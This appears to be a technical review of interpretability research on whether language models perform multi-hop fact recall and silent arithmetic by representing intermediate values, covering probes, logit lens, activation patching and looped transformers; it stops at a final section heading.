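A similar experiment with entities named in the prompt makes the alternative explanation even less likely. Replacing "France" with "China" in the hidden states changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. To do this by inserting answers, the "China" vector would have to contain all three and supply the right one each time. The same kind of swap, tried with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled.

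Swaps were most reliable for countries and did poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated among concepts only weakly aligned with their J-lens vectors before the swap. A model might not use these concepts in its computation, or it might represent them in directions the J-lens doesn't capture. A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that a model skipped the bridge entity.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

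*Layer-Order Inversion* found many cases where the bridge entity did not become decodable before the answer, although a strictly sequential process should produce that order. The paper applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions of two to four hops for which the model knew each individual fact and gave the right final answer. For each question, it recorded the lowest layer where the first bridge entity appeared at the end of the subject's name, and the lowest layer where the answer appeared at the last token of the prompt. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

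| Hops | Average first layer, bridge entity | Average first layer, answer | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

The researchers describe two-hop questions as showing no inversion, which is true of the average layers, but the answer still appeared first in 37% of individual questions. This may largely be noise, because the answer would come first a little less than half the time if the two layers varied randomly over the same range. Only the rate for four-hop questions is clearly higher than that.

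Patchscopes is also least reliable in the low layers, where its replies can mention a common country or city by coincidence. The researchers tried two filters that discarded most of the replies least related to the question. The answer still came first on average for four-hop questions, but with one filter the gap shrank to less than a fifth of a layer. Some questions may also be answerable by a shortcut, since requiring the model to answer correctly does not exclude them.

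The researchers propose that the model begins to recall likely answers at the last token in the low layers, based on the wording of the whole question, before it has worked through the chain. They suggest that attention in the higher layers then picks out the relevant information. They compare the early recall to intuition. Early recall would also give another explanation for back-patching, because inserting a state from a late layer into a low layer may simply make the answer available earlier.

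To test whether this early information affects the answer, they replaced parts of the model's computation with values from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, changing the low layers at the last few tokens had more effect than changing them at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, changing the last few tokens had much less effect than changing the subject. But it was in Llama 3 8B that the answer came before the first bridge entity on average, for four-hop questions. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came first on average at every chain length. The two main pieces of evidence for the proposal therefore come from different models, and the early answers in Llama 3 8B may have little influence on its final answer.

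### When the bridge entity is there but the second fact is out of reach

A model can find the bridge entity at the right time and still fail to use it. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of their single facts out of the two-hop training questions. Even after two million steps, the model could not combine these facts with each other, although it had learned each one.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used a similar experiment to explain why a set-aside fact causes much more trouble as the second hop than as the first. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, so the first hop was not the obstacle.

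They also tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way regardless of how a question refers to it. Suppose that Ann is both Bob's mother and Carol's boss. The researchers inserted the layer-5 state for "Carol's boss" into a question about Bob's mother. Early in training, this usually prevented the model from reaching the right answer. Later it usually didn't, and the change happened as the model got better at new two-hop questions. The model had apparently developed a shared representation of Ann that its upper layers could use.

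But the upper layers can use that representation only for facts they have learned. When the model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers merely convert it into an output. The researchers checked this by fitting a linear map from the layer-5 state to the final state. The map was almost perfect for single-hop questions but considerably worse for two-hop ones, where the upper layers still had to retrieve a fact. A fact the model has seen only on its own is therefore stored in layers too low for it to serve as the second hop.

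If this explanation is right, looping the layers should help. The researchers trained a version that ran the same four layers twice. It correctly answered 97% of questions when only the second fact was set aside, and 84% when both were. On natural-language questions made from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Looping did not solve the problem for facts learned later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to transformers that reuse their layers. When a new fact was the first hop, the models could often find the bridge entity and complete the chain immediately. When it was the second hop, they failed even though the logit lens showed the correct bridge entity.

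He and colleagues also found the opposite case. They gave one model extra training questions in which the set-aside facts served as the second hop. It learned to answer new questions accurately, but its answers did not depend on a bridge entity that the logit lens could find in the middle layers. The lens might have missed such an entity, but the model also failed to combine new facts with old ones, even when the new fact was the first hop. The researchers take this failure as evidence that the model used a different method.

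### How much of the sequential account survives

There is good evidence that, for some questions, some models find the bridge entity in lower layers and use it in higher ones. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed a person or animal partway through the model's computation and found the effect at the expected depth. Stricter versions of this idea are wrong, however. The bridge entity need not appear at the end of the subject's name, since all the people in the four-hop chains appeared at the last token. A model that finds the bridge entity may not use it, and the answer can become decodable before the bridge entity does, at least in longer chains.

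*Layer-Order Inversion* offers a looser account, in which several routes contribute to the same answer:

P(answer) = P(hop by hop) × P(answer given hop by hop) + P(direct recall) × P(answer given direct recall) + other routes

A mix of routes fits the varied results better than a single fixed route, but without an independent estimate of how much each route contributes, it could fit almost any result. Swaps like Gurnee and colleagues' could help estimate the hop-by-hop route's contribution. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6, the hop-by-hop route probably matters for that question. If the answer stays at 8, the model may have recalled it directly, or the swap may have missed part of the model's representation of the spider.

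## Why could probes not tell composing models from memorising ones?

In early 2025, Johnston and colleagues probed small transformers that they had trained from scratch. The models differed clearly in how they generalised and how much they stored, but the probes did not show the difference. Probes should have been able to detect it, because a model that combines two facts needs some trace of the bridge entity, whereas a model that has memorised the answer to every two-hop question does not.

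The models learned about invented populations of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had a random first, middle and last name, 17 relations to other people, and four properties (birth city, birth date, employer and university). The researchers chose every relation at random, so Ann could be Bob's parent without Bob being her child. A model therefore could not use family logic to guess an answer.

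The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters and, in the main experiments, four layers. The training data included every fact by itself in a one-hop question, such as "What was Bob's mother?", and had ten two-hop questions, such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?", for each one-hop question. Only the answers counted towards the training loss. Training typically lasted about 10 million steps, or 160 billion tokens.

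### Three ways to answer the questions

The simplest algorithm is a table with a separate entry for every two-hop question. With N people and R relations, there are NR² questions. Storing each answer, which is one of N people, takes log₂ N bits, so the table needs NR² log₂ N bits.

Storing only the single facts takes far fewer bits, N R log₂ N, and a model could answer a two-hop question by looking up two of them in a row. But a transformer that finds Bob's mother in layer 2 can't go back to layer 1 to look up her boss. Johnston and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to need two copies of the facts, one in lower layers for the first hop and one in higher layers for the second. A model that could run the same layers again would need only one copy.

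For 10,000 people and 17 relations, log₂ N is about 13.3, which gives these figures:

| Algorithm | Storage | Parameters needed at 2 bits each | Answers a new combination of practised hops | Answers with a fact it has seen only by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 38.4 million bits | 19.2 million | No | No |
| Two copies of the facts | 4.5 million bits | 2.3 million | Yes | No |
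| One reusable copy | 2.3 million bits | 1.1 million | Yes | Yes |

The names and the four properties add to all three totals. Even without them, the table would not fit in the largest model.

The last two columns are predictions about generalisation. Suppose the training data includes questions about Bob's mother's birth city and Carol's boss's employer, and that Bob's mother and Carol's boss are both Ann. A model with two copies of the facts has been trained on "Bob's mother" as a first hop and "Ann's employer" as a second, so it can answer a new question about Bob's mother's employer. If "Ann's employer" had appeared only in a one-hop question, the model would fail because its upper copy would lack that fact. A model with one reusable copy would succeed in both cases, and one with a lookup table would fail in both.

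### Counting the bits in a model

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers of many shapes and sizes on invented biographies. They found that, with enough training, the models stored up to about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

Researchers estimate how much a model has stored by subtracting the information it still lacks, as measured by its loss, from the total information in the facts. For example, if a model trained on 17 relations for 10,000 people has an average loss of 3 bits per answer, it has stored about 10.3 of the 13.3 bits in each of the 170,000 facts, or 1.75 million bits in all.

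For two-hop questions, the estimate of how much information a model stores depends on which algorithm it uses. If a model looks up two facts and gets each right with probability p, it answers correctly with probability of about p², so each look-up accounts for half the loss. A model that has memorised a table of answers makes only one look-up. Johnston and colleagues calculated the stored information under each assumption and compared the results with the 2-bit limit. The assumption that models store two copies of the facts fitted best. As the models grew, their estimated content rose from far below the limit to just under it, then levelled off as they ran out of facts to learn.

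This is strong evidence against the table, which would take 8.5 times as many bits as two copies. It is weaker evidence for two copies over one, because they differ only by a factor of two and the limit is uncertain by about that much. *Physics of Language Models* found a limit of only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6. Johnston and colleagues' one-hop models reached about 1.6. If that is the right limit for their set-up, an estimate close to 2 for two copies is slightly too high, and the models may have stored somewhat less than two full copies.

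A comparison within the study is more convincing. When the models wrote out the bridge entity before answering, they learned more than a model storing two copies could, and approached the limit for a model storing one. Any error in the limit would also affect the models that answered directly, so it can't easily explain the difference.

### Holding out parts of the questions

For the generalisation tests, Johnston and colleagues removed seven kinds of item from the two-hop training questions:

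- certain first people
- certain first relations
- certain bridge entities
- certain second relations or properties
- certain pairs of a first person and a first relation
- certain pairs of a bridge entity and a second relation or property
- certain complete questions

The one-hop questions still covered every fact. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than uniform guessing on the first six sets, but they could answer complete questions they had never seen. The two-copy explanation predicts this pattern.

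The results were less clear-cut for models that wrote out the bridge entity. These models always generalised to new pairs of a bridge entity and a second fact, as expected from one reusable copy, but never to new first people. Results on the other sets varied from run to run. The storage estimate is therefore an imperfect guide to how a model generalises, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge.

They also produced models that memorised, by giving each person four relations instead of 17. There were still ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question, but they were spread over far fewer combinations. Improving the answer to a single two-hop question therefore reduced the loss 2.5 times as much as improving the answer to a single one-hop question, compared with about 0.6 times as much with 17 relations. The four-relation models started memorising two-hop answers and ran out of capacity for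 the single facts that would have let them compose. They barely learned the one-hop questions, generalised to none of the held-out sets, and stored about as much information as expected if they were storing a table of answers.

### Does a transformer really need two copies?

Later experiments support the prediction about second hops. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used almost the same sentence format with two separate groups of 500 entities. Their models learned all the single facts about both groups but saw two-hop questions about only one. A standard eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other group. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), whose data covered 100,000 people, models recalled up to 97% of single facts about a held-out group but could rarely combine them.

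If the second copy is the obstacle, a looped transformer should do better, since it runs the same layers twice. Looping doesn't increase the number of facts a model can store per parameter, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), so any benefit must come from using the facts more efficiently. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looping helped with new two-hop questions, but accuracy stayed far from perfect. Zhang and Chen's plain looped model failed on the second group as badly as the standard one. When they changed the design to feed the bridge entity into the second pass as an ordinary input token, two of three versions answered nearly all the questions. One copy can therefore serve both hops, but only if the first hop's result arrives in a form the second hop can use.

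This success depended on computing the training loss only on the answers. When Zhang and Chen computed it on every token, as developers do with language models, one of the two successful versions failed completely, and the other peaked at an average of 78% and then declined. Johnston and colleagues also computed the loss only on the answers, so their results might change too if it covered every token.

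The two-copy rule is also too strict about the first hop. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that a model that had seen a fact only on its own could, after long training, use it as the first hop but never as the second. The model succeeded on the first hop when 80% of the single facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, but not when 50% or 30% did. Balesni and colleagues' experiment with Nadia and Scala also succeeded with a new first fact.

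Theory does not settle the matter either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proved a lower limit on the storage needed to answer such questions without written reasoning. For 10,000 people and 17 relations, the limit is about 1.9 million bits for the whole model. This is slightly less than one copy, so the evidence for a second copy comes from the experiments.

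### What the probes found

Johnston and colleagues then trained linear probes to find the bridge entity at three places in a two-hop question: the first person's name, the first relation, and the second relation or property. For comparison, they trained other probes to find an arbitrary relation of the same person. If a model has worked out who Bob's mother is, probes should find her more easily than, say, his best friend.

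The table shows the losses for the largest model, which had 13.6 million parameters. The first number in each pair is for the bridge entity and the second for an arbitrary relation. An uninformed guess has a loss of 6.47.

| Layer | First person's name | First relation | Second relation or property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 / 4.07 | 6.38 / 6.44 | 6.40 / 6.46 |
| 2 | 4.47 / 4.58 | 5.47 / 5.60 | 5.98 / 6.10 |
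| 3 | 4.69 / 4.82 | 5.59 / 5.72 | 6.09 / 6.21 |
| 4 | 5.89 / 5.81 | 3.81 / 3.82 | 6.93 / 7.00 |

The paper says the probes failed to recover the intermediate entity, but they did find some information about it. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 6.47 to 3.81 is like narrowing about 645 possibilities to 45. However, the probes found nearly as much about the best friend as about the mother. At layer 4, on the first relation, the two losses differ by only 0.01.

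The difference of 0.13 at layers 2 and 3 probably comes from something other than a faint sign of the bridge entity, such as the bridge entities being slightly easier to guess in general. The first three layers of the name column also show differences of 0.09 to 0.13, and those can't reflect the question, because at "Bob" the model has not yet received the next word, which could be "mother" or "boss".

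The lowest loss in the relation column is also of little help. If the probes read each layer's output, the state after layer 4 is the last one at that position, so the model could not have used it at later tokens to find the mother's boss. It could use the states after layers 2 and 3, but there the probes narrowed 645 possibilities only to about 240. Yet this model answered questions almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.19. If it did so by composing, it must have identified the mother much more precisely somewhere.

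### All of Bob's relations at once

One possible reason the mother was no easier to find than the best friend is that the model had retrieved both. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a transformer can represent a person as the sum of vectors for everyone and everything related to that person. A small MLP then selects the relation in the question. To test this, they froze a trained MLP and gave the model new subject vectors built from a different set of facts. The MLP still selected the right answers.

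A state of this kind would contain Bob's mother, best friend and boss all at once, before the model selected one. The best possible probe at "Bob" would have to spread its probability over 17 people, giving a loss of about 2.83. The measured loss of 3.98 is compatible with this. However, Ravfogel and colleagues mainly studied one-layer models in which each subject was a single token, whereas Johnston and colleagues' models would have had to build the sum from the parts of a name.

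The probes may also have supplied the information themselves, by memorising which names go with Bob. The paper does not report the number of examples, how they were split, or any control task. There is some reason to suspect this because the memorising model had barely learned to answer one-hop questions, but a probe reading all three places at layer 4 still reached a loss of 4.64 for the bridge entity.

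A more charitable explanation of that result is that a memorising model may store the answers about Bob's mother, Ann (her boss, her best friend and so on), in the state at "mother". Anyone else whose mother is Ann has the same set of answers, so their states could resemble Bob's. A probe could then decode Ann from the stored answers, even though the model never looked her up.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

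Some of the probes clearly overfitted. In the largest model, the loss for the bridge entity on the second relation or property was 6.93 at layer 4, worse than an uninformed guess. At the same layer, a probe given all three places had a loss of 4.32, compared with 3.81 for the probe given only the first relation. The larger probe could have matched the smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, so its higher loss also points to overfitting. Some readings may still be useful, but the losses overstate how hard the bridge entity was to find.

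The probes also scored only the first token of the bridge entity's name. With random names, many people share a first token, so even a perfectly accurate probe would not have identified the person. The first token may also be hard for a probe to learn. Johnston and colleagues note in their storage calculation that a model with two copies could use any internal code for Ann, provided that the upper copy used the same code. If the code doesn't reflect the spelling of her name, the probe must learn which codes belong to people whose names start with "Ann". One-hop training probably limits which codes the model can use, since it must also be able to write her name.

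The comparison between memorising and composing models was uneven too. The memorising model had 890,320 parameters, as did one of the models that the researchers classed as composing. At layer 4, with all three places combined, the probe's loss was 4.64 for the memorising model and 5.46 for the composing one, although one would expect the composing model's to be lower. But people in the memorising model's data had only four relations. A probe that could only narrow the answer to the people connected to Bob would have four candidates for the memorising model and 17 for the composing one, a difference of about 1.4 in loss. The composing model had also learned very little, with a question-answering loss of 8.18. The larger composing models had learned much more, but there was no memorising model of the same size to compare them with.

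Johnston and colleagues did not run the logit lens, which Wang and colleagues had used successfully, because they expected supervised probes to find more. Their introduction describes Wang and colleagues' method as supervised probing, but a later section correctly calls it a logit lens. The lens would have been a useful check on probes this prone to overfitting, because it has no parameters to fit.

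### Why other readouts succeeded

Yao and colleagues had much more success with linear probes, which found all the bridge entities at the last token before the answer. Their invented people had one-token names, so a correct prediction identified the person. They trained the probes on 80% of their test questions and evaluated them on the rest.

Johnston and colleagues' tables leave out the last token before the answer, which comes after the second relation or property in their format. Their probes may therefore have missed the place where the model combined the two facts. Word order makes this less certain. Yao and colleagues asked about "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer", so their models processed both relations before the person and could not start resolving them until the end. In "Bob's mother's boss", by contrast, a model can identify the mother before it reads "boss".

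Where a model has to give its answers also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model learned from one-hop training to output the bridge entity at the first relation, and the logit lens found it there. Ye and colleagues used the same format. Johnston and colleagues put a question mark between the relation and the answer, so their models never had to output the mother's name at the word "mother".

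*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found a similar contrast in a large pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, by applying the logit lens to prompts about 1,302 books and other works whose authors the model knew. At the end of "was written by", the author was among the lens's top ten tokens for 78% of the works. At the corresponding position in prompts such as "The person who wrote [title] died in", the author was in the top ten for at most 0.1% of the works at every layer from 8 to 26. So running a lens on Johnston and colleagues' models might not have helped at the first relation, though it could have helped just before the answer.

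### Readable in a memorising model

Even a perfect readout might not have separated composing models from memorising ones. Ye and colleagues followed one eight-layer model as it first memorised its training questions and later learned to answer new ones. At layer 5, on the first relation, the logit lens identified the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases during the memorising phase and in 98.8% once the model could answer new questions built from practised facts. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the bridge entity was easy to read before the model could use it to answer new questions.

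Johnston and colleagues found the bridge entity hard to read in both kinds of model, but Ye and colleagues found it easy to read in both phases. The readout did not track the change from memorising to composing in either study.

Ye and colleagues did find two measures that tracked the model's ability to compose. The first was the similarity between hidden states from different questions that led to the same bridge entity, which rose as the model learned to compose. The second was an intervention they call cross-query semantic patching. They took the state at "mother" from a question about Bob's mother and inserted it at the same position in a question about, say, Carol's teacher's employer. If the state stands for Ann and the model uses it, the model should now name Ann's employer. This almost never worked during the memorising phase, despite the 92.1%, but it often worked in the middle layers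 once the model could generalise.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have repeated Johnston and colleagues' probes with these problems fixed. A better test would compare composing and memorising models that have the same size, number of relations and accuracy on the training questions. One way is to compare a single model before and after it learns to generalise, as Ye and colleagues did. Another is to keep 17 relations and raise the ratio of two-hop to one-hop questions from ten to about 43. If Johnston and colleagues are right about why their four-relation models memorised, this would recreate the same pressure to memorise.

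The probes should identify whole people, cover every token up to the answer, and be tested on examples where memorising the training data doesn't help. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, show how to run such a test for single facts, such as a person's employer. They taught looped models about two groups of people, trained their readouts on one group and tested them on the other. Averaged over five kinds of fact, the scores for the two groups differed by less than 0.71 bits at every depth. On a third group, which the models had never seen, the readouts did worse than a uniform guess, so they must have been recovering facts stored in the models. For bridge entities, a researcher could apply this split only to the first person in each question.

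The experiment also needs an intervention. Massoli and colleagues used one on chains of up to ten hops in a looped model with a vocabulary of only 217 tokens. After their probes found the bridge entities in the order of the chain, they replaced only the part of a hidden state that a probe had linked to an entity, and the later entities and the final answer changed to match. As a control, they inserted a state that represented the same entity but came from a question that reached it through a different relation. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so replacing a state did not by itself change the answer.

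Suppose someone ran these tests on Johnston and colleagues' models. If better probes found a representation of the mother, and replacing that representation changed the answer only in the composing models, then the original probes were too weak or in the wrong place. If whole-state patching changed the answer as predicted but the probes still found nothing, the models would be using the mother in a form that a linear probe can't decode. If patching also failed at every layer and position, something other than two look-ups joined by a reusable representation of the mother would have to explain the storage and generalisation results.

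## Do models solve multi-step arithmetic without representing the intermediate values?

Johnston and colleagues' probes failed on small models trained only on facts about invented people. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024, revised 2025) found a similar mismatch in a large general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model solved chains of additions and subtractions without writing any steps, but linear probes found hardly any of the intermediate values. Yu suggests that the model relies on experience instead of working through the chain.

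### What Yu's probes found

A typical five-step problem gives these equations and asks for A:

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1

The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu counts the given 8 as a step, so this five-step problem has four operations and three intermediate values, while a three-step problem has only one.

Every value was a whole number from 0 to 19, so each probe had 20 possible outputs. Yu trained a separate probe for each layer and step, using 1,600 problems for training and 400 for testing. All the probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. To save computation, Yu ran the model with 4-bit weights and averaged the hidden states of each pair of neighbouring layers, which reduced 80 sets of hidden states to 40.

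In the later layers, the probes found the given value and the final answer. They could hardly detect the values in between, especially in longer chains. They could also read the answer without first being able to read the step before it.

Yu ran the same test on a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained to calculate without writing out the steps, by gradually removing them from its training data. In this model, the values became readable one after another. The readability of the second value began to rise sharply at layer 20 in three-step chains and at layer 23 in four-step chains. On five-step chains, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two values.

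| Model | Steps | Original | Equations in reverse order | All values divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

The model with the readable steps was much worse at the task. It scored 4.8% on five-step chains, about what it would get by guessing one of the 20 values at random.

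Yu's "experience" can't mean that Qwen had memorised the chains. Five values from 0 to 19 allow 3.2 million combinations, and the model got 65.2% of the five-step problems right, so it must have calculated the answers. Either the probes missed the intermediate values, or the model used a method that doesn't produce them.

### Were the probes too weak?

Averaging pairs of layers probably did little to hide intermediate values. If h is the state after one layer and u is what the next layer adds, the average of the two states is h + u/2. The average keeps a value already present in h at full strength and a value that first appears in u at half strength. So averaging could hide a value only if the value was faint or lasted for a single layer.

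The small number of training examples is a bigger concern. Qwen2.5-72B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, so a 20-class probe has roughly 100 weights per training example and may have overfitted. But the same kind of probe found the given value and the answer, so the intermediate values must at least have been harder to read than those.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a failed probe on the last token is weak evidence that the information is absent there. Merin made ten copies of each word problem, identical except for one digit, so any difference between the copies' hidden states at the last token must come from that digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the four models tested, compared with 10% by chance. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified it 12% to 27% of the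 time. Even with 45,000 training questions, its accuracy never exceeded 52%.

Merin criticizes Yu's study, among others, for treating a failed probe as evidence that a value is absent, but the criticism only partly applies to Yu. The ordinary probe did poorly because the wording of the problems varied. On bare sums that differed only in their numbers, it recovered both numbers at least 96% of the time. Yu's prompts are more like the bare sums, and Yu's probes did recover the given value, which is also a copy of a number in the prompt.

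### Were the values at an earlier line?

When the model reads "D = E − 5", it has already read "E = 8", so it could calculate D there and let later positions fetch the result through attention. Yu's probes would not have detected this because they read only the last token. Yu's results give the idea some support. When the equations were reversed, so that the model couldn't calculate anything until the last line gave it E, Qwen's accuracy on five-step chains fell from 65.2% to 14.9%.

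Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, probed every token and layer in nine models as they solved problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" in writing. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on sums that were not in the training set. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing its solution, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best for A 17.9%. Once it was writing, both figures were above 97%.

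Kudo and colleagues required 90% accuracy before counting a value as computed, so they concluded that the model works out B only while writing. But 50.5% accuracy is well above the roughly 20% that Merin gives for always choosing the most common value. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 67.4%.

Kudo and colleagues also replaced the hidden states at "B=2+3" in the question, which had almost no effect on the value of B that the 7B model later wrote. The written reasoning repeats the equation, so the model can calculate B again from the copy. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would answer without writing out its reasoning.

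Merin tested the same 7B model without written reasoning. It solved 69% of these problems, and a probe could read B 74% of the time just before the answer. To find out whether the model had calculated B earlier and carried it forward, Merin copied hidden states between pairs of problems with the same answer. For example, "A=1+B, B=3+2" and "A=2+B, B=2+2" both give A=6. If the model carries B forward as a separate value, copying the states that hold B from the second problem into the first should change the first answer to 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 6.

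Merin replaced the states at all five positions between B's equation and the token before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at the digit that differed between the two problems produced it in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method could detect information the model was using. When the problems differed only in the equation's first digit, replacing the states at its last digit produced the predicted answer in 6% of pairs. This suggests that the model also didn't store B at the end of the equation and read it directly from there.

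This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't normally work out B on B's own line and use it later. The digits' own positions stopped mattering only after layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to gather all three digits late and combine them just before it answers. Merin notes that it might then calculate B as a separate step, or it might look up the answer to the whole combination. A look-up is plausible for three single digits but much less plausible for Yu's longer chains. Merin also found some sign of earlier work. In pairs with different answers, replacing the five positions gave the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer.

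### Skipping the running totals

Yu's chains contain only addition and subtraction, so a model can take a shortcut by combining the numbers in a different order. In the example, 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, it could first combine the four changes (−5, +2, +5 and −1) into +1, then add that to 8. It would then never compute the running totals 3, 5 and 10, and a probe that found no trace of them would be accurate. Merin cites work by Lin and colleagues (2025) showing that models trained from scratch on silent multi-step arithmetic rely on shortcuts.

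Reversing the equations shouldn't change a simple sum, so this shortcut doesn't explain why doing so hurt Qwen's performance so much. The reversed format may have made the problems harder for some other reason, or the model may combine some numbers as it reads and the rest at the end. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could probe every line of Yu's chains, look for partial sums in other orders, and replace the states at each line. Including multiplication would also help, because it limits the orders in which a model can combine the numbers.

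### Calculating over a row of dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on chains with multiplication. In one problem, bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the model has to give 2 × cad − 29. The values in order are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. The prompt also defines variables that the question doesn't need.

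DeepSeek V3 answered 31% of these problems correctly without writing any steps. When the researchers put filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, its accuracy rose to 61%. On a slightly easier version, filler raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 18% to 36%. The filler carries no information about the problem, but each token adds a position where the model's layers can process the question. It doesn't add layers, so the model still has to complete the chain from lower layers to higher ones. Filler placed before the question didn't help, since the model can't draw on the question at those positions.

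The logit lens showed DeepSeek V3's intermediate values both with and without filler. Without filler, they appeared at the position where the model produces its answer, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

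So at least one large model represents the steps of a silent calculation at the kind of position where Yu's probes found almost nothing. The evidence is averaged over 500 problems per condition, so it doesn't show how often the whole sequence appears in a single problem.

Brauer and colleagues also asked for sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In the runs with ten dots, both atomic numbers were still readable when DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, but the sum was among the top two numbers in only 2% of those cases, compared with 22% when it answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, the model usually seems to have retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

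### Reading the values without labels

To make those charts, the researchers had to know which values to look for. They also built a method that starts from the hidden states alone:

1. They apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network.
2. For each token, they subtract its average probability over all the examples at that layer and position. This removes words that appear whatever the question is.
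3. They add up what remains over all layers and positions and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. They give this list to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ask which numbers or things the original model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

On problems the models answered correctly, the better judge recovered the target values 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. Without a judge, the targets were among the top two tokens of the relevant type, such as numbers, in 35% to 85% of cases. When the researchers gave the judge the list from a different problem, it was right only about 1% of the time.

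For the chains, the target was only the variable in the middle, 79 in the example. The other values were harder to find without a judge:

| Value in DeepSeek V3's chain | Example | Among the top two numbers | Among the top ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given number | 50 | 2% | 51% |
| First product | 100 | 11% | 64% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 82% | 97% |
| Second product | 158 | 61% | 93% |
| Answer | 129 | 22% | 80% |

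This method found the values in the middle of the chain, which Yu's probes had missed, but it mostly missed the given number, which the probes had found easily. The models and problems differ, but the difference in readout method may also explain part of the contrast, since a copied number may lie along a direction that a probe can learn but the logit lens doesn't reveal.

The judge made no difference on the chains because their made-up variable names held no clues to the values. It helped most when DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, raising recovery of both from 35% to 82%. Brauer and colleagues argue that the judge was choosing among numbers in the list, not working them out itself. One of their controls suggests that it did some of both. When they replaced the two correct numbers with random ones but left the other words, Sonnet still named both correctly 39% of the time, presumably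 because it recognised the elements and knew their atomic numbers.

The results changed little with the precision of the weights or the type of lens. For the sums of two facts, DeepSeek V3 gave similar readouts with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, so Yu's use of 4-bit weights is unlikely to explain the missing values. Each of the three values was clearest at the same layer and position with a Jacobian lens as with the logit lens, and the accuracy of the two lenses differed by at most two percentage points.

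### Transplanting the dots

A transformer caches what each position makes available to later ones through attention. To test whether the model used the contents of the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the part of the cache for 100 dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value.

Across 409 pairs, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place in the model's predictions for the second. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, though its answer changed in 34.7%. The model still had access to the original question, so it had conflicting information.

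The transplant shows that the dots affect the answer, but it moved everything stored there, which could include the given number or the finished answer as well as the intermediate value. A more precise experiment used sums of two facts and changed only one fact. With 50 dots, the first fact was readable with the logit lens at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. The logit lens had therefore identified the positions responsible for most of the effect.

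### 21, then 42, then 49

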